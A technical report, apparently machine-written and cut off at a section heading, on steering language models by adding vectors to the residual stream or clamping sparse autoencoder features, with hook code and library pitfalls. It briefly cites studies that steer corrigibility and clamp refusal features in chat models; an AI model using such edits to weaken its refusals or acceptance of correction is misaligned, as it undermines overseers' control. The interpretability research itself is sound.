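# Editing a language model's activations during generation by adding vectors or clamping sparse autoencoder features

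## Background: the residual stream, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model takes text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To do this, it produces many intermediate vectors, called activations. Activation steering changes some of these vectors while the model runs to change what it writes. It doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

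Steering mostly involves either adding a vector or clamping features. The first method multiplies a fixed vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at some layer. The second uses a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to convert the activations into a list of feature values, sets one or more of those values to chosen constants, and converts the list back into activations.

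Older ways to change what a model writes include fine-tuning, which changes the weights; prompting, which changes the input; and guided decoding, which changes how a program picks the next word from the model's probabilities. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier work in roughly this way and places its own method in a further group, interventions on activations. Why such an intervention could work depends on what the activations are and how the layers use them.

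### How a transformer produces text

The language models in this report are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 96 in GPT-3). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

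Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now usual description of what happens in between. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. For the vector h_t at token position t, one layer does this:

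h_t ← h_t + Attention(h_1, …, h_t)

h_t ← h_t + MLP(h_t)

Real models also rescale the vector before each part, which these formulas leave out. The running vector h_t is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model that much of the early steering work used, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In the largest models it can have tens of thousands.

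This additive structure makes steering easy to implement. The sum doesn't record where each term came from, so later layers process a vector that a researcher adds in the same way as one that an earlier layer added. The added vector also tends to persist. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information in this way.

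In these models, attention heads take information from the residual stream at earlier positions and add it to the stream at later ones, while the MLP works on each position separately. An edit at one token can therefore affect later tokens through attention, even if nobody edits those tokens.

So far the model has produced only probabilities for the next token. To generate a whole answer, a sampling routine picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating until the answer ends. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred steps. A steering edit can act on the prompt alone or at every step. The choice matters because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, steering at successive positions lets the edit influence predictions throughout a response. The paper also cautions that even a fixed vector's effect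 depends on the state it is added to and on what the remaining layers compute from the result, and this caution applies to all the edits described below.

### Concepts as directions

There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to stand for a concept such as anger. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would produce a model with identical behaviour but entirely different coordinates. If the stream holds recognisable concepts, they should correspond to directions, which researchers have to find.

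The classic evidence for linear representations comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines the general idea precisely. Each concept i has its own direction W_i, and when several concepts are present with intensities x_1, x_2, …, the activation vector is x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …. The model can compute the intensities from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, but the activation vector must be a weighted sum of the directions. The rationale for steering is that moving the activation along W_i should then affect later layers much as a stronger presence of concept i in the text would.

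A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if n is large, it has room for far more than n directions that are *almost* perpendicular. A model trained on much of the internet presumably needs to represent more than 2,304 concepts, so it needs this extra room. Using it is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, but when each concept was absent most of the time, it began to store extra ones at other angles.

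Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. An activity of 10 along the first then registers as an activity of 1 along the second, even though the second concept is absent. This does little harm in ordinary operation, because rare concepts seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out small overlaps. Pushing the activations far along one direction is more harmful, because the interference grows in proportion to the push.

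The steering literature sometimes overstates how settled it is that all this holds for real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge published counterexamples to the hypothesis but keep it as a useful framework, which seems about right. Steering can work even if some concepts are not directions, as long as the concept being steered behaves like one.

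### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one would like to have the list. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to learn it from examples. It takes an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and computes a much longer vector f of M numbers, most of them zero. From f it then tries to rebuild x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

e = x − x̂

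The first line is the encoder, where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that forces most entries to zero. The second line is the decoder, which can also be written as x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + … + f_M d_M, where d_i is the i-th column of W_dec. Each entry i is a *feature*, with an activation value f_i that changes from token to token and a fixed decoder direction d_i. Many SAE builders scale every d_i to length 1, so that the feature contributes a step of f_i units along d_i. The third line defines the reconstruction error e, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. This error is rarely zero, so a clamping edit has to either keep it or discard it.

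The autoencoder is trained to keep e small and to have few nonzero entries in f. Much of this sparsity comes from the function σ, which has three common versions. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. JumpReLU has a learned positive threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.

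Under TopK, a feature can be inactive on a token merely because other features are stronger there. He et al. trained their SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, which computes each feature's value independently of the others.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "latent" for each learned entry, to distinguish it from the concept that the model may or may not hold. Calling the entry a "feature" can lead readers to assume that it matches one human concept. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality. Researchers usually report the average number of active features per token (L0), the share of the activation that the SAE reconstructs, and the rise in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

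Training an SAE yields numbered features, which another language model then labels. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a September 2024 write-up by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a typical pipeline. For each feature, Goodfire collected snippets of text that activated it, both weakly and strongly, and asked Anthropic's model Claude what they had in common. It scored each label by testing whether a language model could use it to tell a snippet that activates the feature from one that does not. It also ran a harder test on the features with the most similar labels, checking whether the label was enough to distinguish the right example from three distractors.

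These tests check only whether the label predicts where the feature is *active*, not what the model writes when the feature is turned up. He et al. separate an encoder view of a feature (which inputs activate it) from a decoder view (the direction it contributes). Labels come from the encoder view, while steering works through the decoder direction. The two views often agree, but they don't have to. Goodfire found that its pipeline struggled with many of the most influential features because these tend to activate on punctuation and special tokens. In these cases, Claude described the token and missed the contextual information the feature carried there.

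### From steering vectors to edited features

Researchers were shifting activations along chosen directions before sparse autoencoders provided dictionaries of them. In image generators, adding a particular vector could make a generated face smile. For language models, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier in 2020 to shift activations towards text with a desired attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues showed that an optimiser could find vectors that made a frozen model produce a given sentence. Both methods required computing gradients for each new case.

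Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, made the search unnecessary. The method takes two short prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads them to equal length. It runs the model on each, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings, added at its best layer, steered more than 90% of completions to the topic, against about 2% without it. However, wedding vocabulary is an easy target, and the first version of the work tested only GPT-2-XL. Later revisions added OPT and LLaMA-3.

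A single pair of prompts is also a noisy source. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" contains whatever else distinguishes those two words for the model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (some later papers cite it as Rimsky et al.), replaced the pair with a dataset of hundreds. Each item is a multiple-choice question with the answer letter already in place, once the letter for the wanted behaviour and once the letter for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference at that letter:

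v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Here D is the dataset, p a question, c₊ and c₋ the two answers, and a(·) the activation at the chosen layer. Because the two prompts in a pair differ by only one token, most of the activation unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The method then adds v at every token position after the user's prompt. Computing the vector took under five minutes on one GPU.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" reports tests of seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy changed little, with a probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. The paper's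 claim that the method consistently steers all the tested behaviours is therefore slightly overstated for that model, at least on multiple-choice questions and at this strength.

Both methods require the researcher to name the contrast in advance, whereas SAEs offered a catalogue of features to browse. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues, trained the first SAEs on language models in 2023, mainly to find interpretable features. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features at its middle layer. They also clamped features and watched the output change, which led to the public demonstration "Golden Gate Claude". Conmy and Nanda published experiments on steering with SAE features the same year. By September 2024, Goodfire had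 released a chat interface for Llama-3-8B in which anyone could turn features up or down, but it had retired the interface by February 2026.

Few people who steer with features train their own SAEs, because open collections exist for several model families. Llama Scope contains 256 SAEs and related networks for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four sites in each of the 32 layers at two dictionary sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Gemma Scope 2, from Google, covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with the largest dictionaries (up to about a million features) at four layers per model. For steering, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at those four layers with 262,000 features, of which between 30 and 60 are active per token. The Python library SAELens loads ready-made SAEs, and its *Usage Guide* gives worked examples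 for both Gemma generations.

The collections differ in whether their training included chat. Most steering targets chat models, but the Llama Scope SAEs were trained on activations from the base model, so the Llama Scope team had to test separately how well they transfer. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a second version of each Gemma Scope 2 SAE on conversations, using real user prompts and Gemma's own replies. Goodfire also had reason to prefer chat data, because the SAEs it trained on web text transferred less well to chat. The company suspected that many features that influence a reply are active only on the special tokens that mark up a conversation, which ordinary web pages do not contain.

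## Adding a vector to the residual stream in a hook

The simplest steering edit is a single addition. At a chosen layer, a hook takes the residual stream x and replaces it with

x' = x + αv

where v is a fixed vector with one entry per dimension of the stream and α is the steering strength. Most of the difficulty lies in when the hook runs and in what the model stores between runs.

### One hook call

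A hook is a function attached to a point in the model. Each time the model computes the activations at that point, the function receives them as a tensor (an array with several axes) of shape batch × positions × width. The batch is the set of texts the model processes in parallel, the positions are their tokens, and the width is the dimension of the residual stream, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. Because v has only the width axis, the PyTorch library repeats it along the other two axes, adding it at every position of every text.

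TransformerLens is a Python library that exposes a model's activations. Its documentation page *The Hook System* specifies that the hook function can return a tensor of the same shape to replace the activation, or return nothing to leave it unchanged. A forgotten return statement can therefore leave a whole experiment unsteered without raising an error. An in-place edit such as `x += alpha * v` is an exception, because it overwrites the tensor's memory and takes effect even if the function returns nothing.

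The following program steers Gemma 2 2B with one SAE feature. It uses SAELens, which builds on TransformerLens. The feature number and the strength are arbitrary.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b", device="cuda")
collection, site = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(collection, site, device="cuda")
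v, alpha = sae.W_dec[1000].detach(), 80.0

def add_delta(x, hook):        # x has shape batch × positions × width
    return x + alpha * v

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[("blocks.12.hook_resid_post", add_delta)]):
    print(model.generate("I think dogs are", max_new_tokens=50))
```

The name `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` refers to the residual stream after layer 12 has added its attention and MLP outputs. The library detaches the hook when the `with` block ends.

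Models from Hugging Face's transformers library have no such named points, so the program attaches the hook to the layer itself. Depending on the model and the library version, the layer returns either the bare tensor or a tuple, a fixed list whose first entry is the residual stream. The hook has to handle both cases and return the same kind of object that it received:

```python
def add_delta(module, inputs, output):
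    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    h = h + alpha * v.to(h.device, h.dtype)
    return (h, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else h

handle = model.model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(add_delta)
try:
    ids = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=50)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

If the hook returns a bare tensor where the model's code expects a tuple, that code takes entry 0 of the tensor, which holds the activations for the first text in the batch. This drops the batch axis, so the program either stops with a shape error or continues with the axes misinterpreted. The `finally` clause removes the hook even if generation fails.

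### The prompt pass and the per-token passes

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer 50. The model first processes the prompt in one pass, and the hook receives a tensor of shape 1 × 20 × 2,304. The activations at the last prompt position yield the probabilities for the first answer token. The sampling routine picks that token, and the model then processes it alone, so the hook receives a tensor of shape 1 × 1 × 2,304. This repeats until the answer is complete. The hook runs 50 times and edits 69 positions, because the model doesn't process the last answer token.

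Processing one token at a time works because the model keeps a key-value cache. An attention head computes three vectors from the stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. For a query q, keys k_j and values u_j, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the head's output as

o = Σ a_j u_j / Σ a_j, with a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d_k)

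where d_k is the length of a key. The head thus averages the values and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. A position's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so the program can compute them once and store them for every layer. The stored keys and values are the cache.

The hook changes the stream after layer 12, so layers 13 to 25 compute their keys and values from the edited stream, and the program stores them in the cache. Removing the hook stops further additions but leaves the cache unchanged, so every later token still attends to the edited keys and values in those 13 layers. To remove the edit, the program has to discard the cache and process the text again. Otherwise, in a chat program that reuses the cache between turns, a user may switch steering off and still get answers that depend on it.

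In layers 0 to 12, the cache contains exactly what an unedited model would have computed for the same tokens. The edit affects those layers only by changing which tokens the model generates.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary steering is unstable because an edit travels up through the remaining layers and forward to later tokens, which are edited too, so small changes can add up to too strong a push. The paper's method instead processes the prompt, adds separate vectors to the cached keys and values of one position in every layer, and then generates normally, without editing the residual stream. Since the cached entries of that position don't pass through any further layers, the edits cannot build on one another there. By the time the cache exists, the model has already used the last prompt position to predict the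 next token, so the method appends a neutral token, such as a newline, to make sure that the edited entry influences the first word of the answer.

Belitsky and colleagues used this method to make small models reason step by step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of all six models they tested. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, while with ordinary activation steering it scored 74.2%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, four models gained less than a percentage point each and two lost accuracy. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but that description fits ARC-Challenge better than GSM8K.

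### Editing the prompt, the answer or both

Activation addition edits only the prompt pass, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) edits every position after the user's prompt. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit that implements both. The paper defines CAA the same way, but its worked example sets the token scope to "all". Two CAA experiments can therefore edit different tokens, so a report of steering results should state which tokens were edited.

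A hook can use the length of the position axis to distinguish the prompt pass from later passes, which have one position each. This test fails for a one-token prompt, or with the cache off, because the model then reprocesses the whole text at every step. A hook that edits only tensors with one position also misses the last prompt position. The model generates the first answer token from that position, so that token is unsteered. An experiment on refusals, where the opening word matters a lot, could fail for this reason alone.

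The effect of an added vector on an attention head depends on which positions the hook edits. If we ignore layer normalisation and position encoding and hold the query fixed, adding αv at position j adds αW_V v to that position's value, where W_V is the matrix that turns the stream into values. It also multiplies the position's attention weight a_j by exp(α q·W_K v / √d_k) before the softmax normalises the weights, where W_K is the matrix for keys. If the hook adds the same vector at every position, this factor cancels and the head's output shifts by exactly αW_V v. If the hook edits a single position, the shift in that position's value is scaled by the attention the position receives.

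Zhu and Zhu turn this into a rule for exchanging positions for strength. Adding λv at a set S of positions has about the same effect on a head as adding βv at the single position j if

β = λ · (Σ_{i in S} a_i) / a_j

This value of β gave the smallest average mismatch of the strengths Zhu and Zhu tried on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B. The formula applies to one head and one query at a time, so it doesn't yield a single best strength for a whole answer. Zhu and Zhu still choose their strengths by experiment.

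Their main result is that short edits often kept much of the control and lowered accuracy on general tests less than steering throughout the answer. They compared edits to one token, five tokens and the whole answer, all starting at the final prompt token, on four models and five tasks. The effect of an edit could also appear long after it ended. In two of the tasks, the edit determined how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases, and might have done better with finer tuning. For additive steering, they tried only the strengths 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best strength for steering throughout could easily lie between two of these.

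A vector trained for the prompt alone can do better still. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that vectors trained to edit only a few prompt tokens outperformed full-sequence vectors on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts. They attribute the difference to excessive intervention during generation, which can lower text quality at any steering strength.

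Nobody has yet established how a brief edit keeps affecting the output after it ends. Zhu and Zhu name two possibilities: a lasting change in the model's internal state, and the generated words, which become context for what follows. Their experiments don't separate the two. One test would be to stop a steered answer after a few words, discard the cache, and let the unedited model continue from the text. If the behaviour persists, the text alone is enough to sustain it.

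A hook can also act on only some of the answer tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) applies a fixed SAE direction at a random subset of generation steps, without a trained selector. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares rules for choosing the tokens while keeping the direction, the layer and the strength per token constant. A fair comparison needs such controls, because a rule that selects more tokens at the same strength also makes a larger total edit.

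### Where the vector comes from

The hook works in the same way whatever the origin of v, but the origin determines what a given α means.

Many experiments use a difference of mean activations, as in CAA. *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes a concept's vector by taking the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words. The paper deliberately keeps each vector at its raw length, so the same α changes the activations more for some concepts than for others. When it compares extraction methods, it rescales all the vectors to a common length so that only their directions differ. For an addition, the quantity to report is α times the length of v, since α alone can't be compared across vectors.

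Researchers can also train v, as Subramani and colleagues did for single sentences in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They tried adding the vector at several points in the model, either at the first step only or at every step. Later work trains one vector on many examples of a behaviour. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the strength together with the direction, which removes the separate search for α.

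With an SAE, v is the feature's decoder direction d_i. In the equations above, d_i is a column of W_dec, but SAELens stores that matrix with one row per feature, so the code uses `sae.W_dec[1000]`. If d_i has length 1, adding αd_i changes the activation by the same vector that raising the feature's value by α would add to the SAE's reconstruction. The hook doesn't run the encoder, so the program can save d_i and unload the SAE. The hook adds to the original activation instead of replacing it with a reconstruction, so it introduces no reconstruction error. Clamping, covered in the next section, does need the feature's current value.

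Several deltas at the same layer add up to a single vector, α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + …, so their order doesn't matter. The angles between the vectors affect the size of the sum. For example, adding two unit vectors 60 degrees apart, each with a strength of 10, gives a sum of length 17.3, compared with 14.1 for perpendicular vectors. The sum's component along each vector is 15 instead of 10. Strengths that work well separately can therefore be too high together.

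Deltas at different layers don't simply sum, because the earlier edit changes the outputs of the layers in between. Adding αv at each of five successive layers also puts about 5αv into the stream, since the stream keeps what each hook adds.

### Storing the delta in the weights

A constant delta at every position is the same thing as a bias, the fixed offset that many network layers add to their output. In GPT-2, the MLP at the end of a layer computes W_out z + b, where z holds the activities of its neurons and b is the bias. The layer adds the result to the stream h. With the steering vector, the layer's output is

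h + (W_out z + b) + αv = h + W_out z + (b + αv)

Replacing b with b + αv thus gives the same output without a hook. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that a freely chosen vector can, in principle, be added before or after the MLP's output joins the stream with the same effect. The location matters when the edit depends on the current activation, because the MLP's output and the full stream contain different information.

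*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) seems to contradict this by stating that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights. That is correct for weight matrices. A matrix multiplies z, so its output is zero whenever z is zero, and no change to the matrix can produce a constant. The offset needs a bias term. The paper contrasts the constant offset with projection steering, which removes the component of the activations along a direction d of length 1. This operation is linear, so replacing W_out with W_out − dd^T W_out, where d^T is d written as a row, has the same effect.

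The MLPs in the standard Llama and Gemma models have no output bias, so storing the delta as one means adding a parameter to the architecture. Gemma 2 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so the new bias has to come after the normalisation, which would otherwise change it. A bias applies at every position, in the prompt and in the answer, so it can't replace a delta that acts only on the prompt or only on selected tokens.

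Because of this equivalence, steering with a trained vector is a very small form of fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains such vectors in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The code adds each vector to a decoder layer's output, and each vector starts at zero so that the model is unchanged at first. The experiments used learning rates 5 to 1,000 times those for training the full model.

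*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector with bias-only fine-tuning. The two methods can compute the same function but learn differently because their gradients differ. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the stream at the edited layer, the gradient for the steering vector is αg. The gradient for a bias inside the block also depends on the functions that follow the bias. If the layer adds its output directly to the stream after the bias, as in the GPT-2 example, the two gradients differ only by the factor α.

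A slightly larger weight change makes the steering strength depend on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper on image generators, considers a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest version of a common fine-tuning method. The LoRA adds the matrix ba^T to a weight matrix, where a and b are vectors. For an input z, this adds (a·z)b to the output, so b acts as a steering vector whose strength, a·z, varies from token to token.

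### What later layers do with the delta

After the hook returns, the later layers and the unembedding matrix receive a residual stream that includes αv. The added vector affects the next token directly, by raising the logits of tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to v, and indirectly, by changing what the later layers compute.

Both routes pass through normalisation. In Llama and Gemma, each attention part, each MLP and the unembedding matrix receive a rescaled copy of the stream. Apart from learned factors for each dimension, the rescaling gives every activation the same length:

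N(x) = √n · x / ‖x‖

The effect of adding a vector αv to the residual stream depends on its length relative to the activation's. Adding a vector of length 50 is a large change to an activation of length 60 and a small one to an activation of length 600. In most transformers, activations in the stream grow longer from layer to layer, so the same αv is a smaller relative change at a later layer.

The rescaling also makes the effect nonlinear in α. Suppose v has length 1 and is perpendicular to x. After the edit and the rescaling, the component along v is proportional to α/√(‖x‖² + α²), and the original activation shrinks by the factor ‖x‖/√(‖x‖² + α²):

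| α as a multiple of ‖x‖ | Component along v | Factor on the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For small α, the component along v grows in proportion to α and the rest of the activation hardly changes. Beyond about α = ‖x‖, increasing α adds little along v and mainly shrinks the rest of the activation, including information about the preceding text. When α is ten times ‖x‖, the next layer receives almost the same input whatever the prompt was.

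The layers add further nonlinearity. MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to their input, and some activate only when the edit pushes them past a threshold. Attention weights depend exponentially on the dot product of query and key, so a moderate change in a key can shift a head's attention to a different position. A linear estimate, in which doubling α doubles the change in every logit, is reliable only for small edits.

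The same vector can work well on one prompt and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each input, they consider the line from the current activation to one that would express the wanted concept fluently. A steering vector has a part along this line and a part perpendicular to it. In their theory, the perpendicular part can help or hinder the concept, depending on the other concepts present in that input. One can estimate the length of this part in advance, but not whether it will help. They report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts and several models, although they assume that concepts are linear directions.

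### Common faults

Most mistakes in a steering program don't raise an error, because a vector from the wrong place usually still has the right shape. The output is just weaker or stranger than it should be, which is easy to mistake for a flaw in the method.

Adding a vector at the wrong layer is a common mistake, and it causes no shape error because every layer's residual stream has the same width. When a Hugging Face model returns the activations of all its layers, entry 0 is the embedding and entry 13 is the output of layer 12. Hook names also vary. The output of layer 5 is named `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens's older model class, but `blocks.5.hook_out` in the newer TransformerBridge unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. SAEs from SAELens store the name of their hook point in their metadata, and reading it from there is safer than typing it.

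The way the weights are loaded can also cause a mismatch between the model and the SAE. By default, the older class in TransformerLens rewrites the weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. This preserves the model's predictions but may change its internal activations. Most SAEs were trained on the raw activations, so the change can break them, according to the SAELens documentation, which recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` instead. The symptoms are a large reconstruction error and an unusual number of active features on ordinary text. Running the SAE on a few sentences before steering reveals this problem, and usually a wrong layer as well.

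The first token needs separate treatment. In many models its activation has a far larger norm than any other, and many attention heads attend to it when no other token is relevant. Adding a modest delta changes this activation very little, but replacing it or adding an enormous delta can disturb every later token. SAEs also often reconstruct it badly, and one SAELens example excludes position 0 when counting active features.

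Padding can also cause code to select the wrong token positions. To process texts of unequal length together, a program fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the attention mask hides from the real tokens. Adding v to the padding is therefore usually harmless. But if the padding is on the left, position 0 is no longer the first real token, and if it is on the right, the last position may not be the end of the prompt. A steering vector computed by averaging activations at these positions will include activations from padding tokens.

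Hooks that stay attached are probably the most misleading fault, because they also steer the supposedly unsteered baseline and shrink the measured effect towards zero. TransformerLens removes hooks automatically only if the program added them through `run_with_hooks` or a `with model.hooks(...)` block. Other hooks stay attached until the program calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`, and even that call leaves permanent hooks in place unless the program explicitly includes them. Leftover hooks also accumulate, so running the same notebook cell three times attaches three hooks and triples the steering strength.

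Two quick checks catch many of these errors. The first is to generate text with α = 0 and random sampling off, which should match the unhooked model's output. The second is to print the tensor's shape inside the hook, which shows how often the hook runs and on how many positions.

### Software and standard tests

Instead of using a hook, one can replace a layer with a wrapper, a small module that calls the original layer and adds the vector to the result. *implementing activation steering*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, includes this method and recommends it for learning, since it needs no extra library and shows exactly what happens where. But wrappers become awkward to extend to other models, so the Python library Steering Vectors uses hooks. According to its documentation, every type of layer would need its own wrapper, and wrappers change the model's architecture, which can cause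 unexpected behavior in other code. The library trains and applies vectors for Hugging Face models, including GPT, LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral and Pythia.

AI Steerability 360 splits a steering method into four parts: an estimator that computes the vector, a selector that picks the layer, a transform that edits the activation, and a gate that controls whether the edit is applied at each step. Activation addition and CAA share the transform and the gate, but differ in how they compute the vector and which positions they edit. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical drawback of hooks is that they tie generation to Hugging Face's library, which is much slower than specialised programs such as vLLM. Large benchmarks are therefore slow to run, although they are the best way to find out how much steering has damaged a model. A recent plug-in, vLLM-Hook, may remove this obstacle, and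 the IBM team plans to support it.

For standard tests, the usual program is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which includes more than 60 academic benchmarks. It has supported steered models since March 2025. According to the README of EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the user chooses the model type `steered` and passes the path to a file that describes the edit:

```
lm_eval --tasks hellaswag --device cuda:0 --model steered \
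    --model_args steer_path=steer_config.pt,pretrained=EleutherAI/pythia-160m
```

The file is either a PyTorch file or a CSV table. For each layer, the PyTorch file contains the steering vector, a bias, a coefficient and an action such as `add`. With a CSV table, the harness gets the vector from an SAE. Each row specifies the loader (`sparsify` or `sae_lens`), the SAE, the layer, the feature number and the coefficient. Each loader requires an optional package. The user also has to install PyTorch and transformers, which the basic installation has not included since December 2025.

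The README's example command uses Pythia-160M. The vector in its example PyTorch file has 768 random entries, so it fits that model but only demonstrates the format. The example CSV file uses feature 30 of an SAE for Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, so anyone who swaps that file into the command also has to change the model.

Many of the harness's tasks are multiple-choice questions, which it scores without generating text. It runs the model on the question followed by each possible answer and compares the answers' probabilities. The hook therefore receives the activations for the question and answer in a single pass, and an unrestricted delta edits them at every position. The score shows whether the edited model still gives the right answer the highest probability, but it can't show faults that build up over hundreds of generated tokens. Detecting those requires tasks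 in which the model writes its own answer. For a fair baseline, the user can run the same command with the coefficient set to zero, which removes the edit but keeps the code path identical.

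## Clamping features and decoding back to the residual stream

Adding a fixed vector shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, even where the concept is already strong. Clamping instead sets the feature to a chosen value, whatever its original value.

### The algorithm

The hook receives an activation x and a list of pairs (i, c_i), each consisting of a feature number and the value to give that feature. It then takes these steps:

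1. Encode x into the feature values f.
2. Decode f into the reconstruction x̂ and compute the error e = x − x̂.
3. Copy f, and overwrite entry i of the copy with c_i for every pair in the list.
4. Decode the edited copy.
5. Add e to the result, or leave it out.
6. Return the result in place of x.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet this way, keeping the error and editing every token position. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the same procedure on Gemma 2 and also edit the special token that begins each text. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe step 5 as optional, but they add the error back in their main experiments, where they clamp features that make Phi-3 Mini refuse requests.

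The following hook uses the model and the SAE loaded in the previous section. The feature numbers and values are again arbitrary.

```python
edits = {1000: 80.0, 2000: 0.0}       # feature number: value
keep_error = True

def clamp_features(x, hook):          # x has shape batch × positions × width
    f = sae.encode(x)                 # batch × positions × number of features
    g = f.clone()
    for i, c in edits.items():
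        g[..., i] = c
    out = sae.decode(g)
    if keep_error:
        out = out + (x - sae.decode(f))
    return out.to(x.dtype)

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[("blocks.12.hook_resid_post", clamp_features)]):
    print(model.generate("I think dogs are", max_new_tokens=50))
```

The second line of the function needs to copy f. If the code overwrites f itself and computes the error afterwards, the error cancels the edit. The hook then returns x̂' + (x − x̂') = x, where x̂' is the edited reconstruction, and the model writes the same text as it would without steering. Clamping a feature to an extremely high value is a quick test for this bug, because the text should become incoherent if the edit works.

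SAELens can also add the SAE's reconstruction error back automatically. The user's code attaches the SAE to the model, sets `use_error_term` to `True`, and edits the feature values at a hook point inside the SAE, `blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post`. The same documentation has an example for another library, NNsight, which zeroes the ten strongest features at each position and writes back the decoded result without the error, so the two examples are not interchangeable.

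### Clamping as an additive delta

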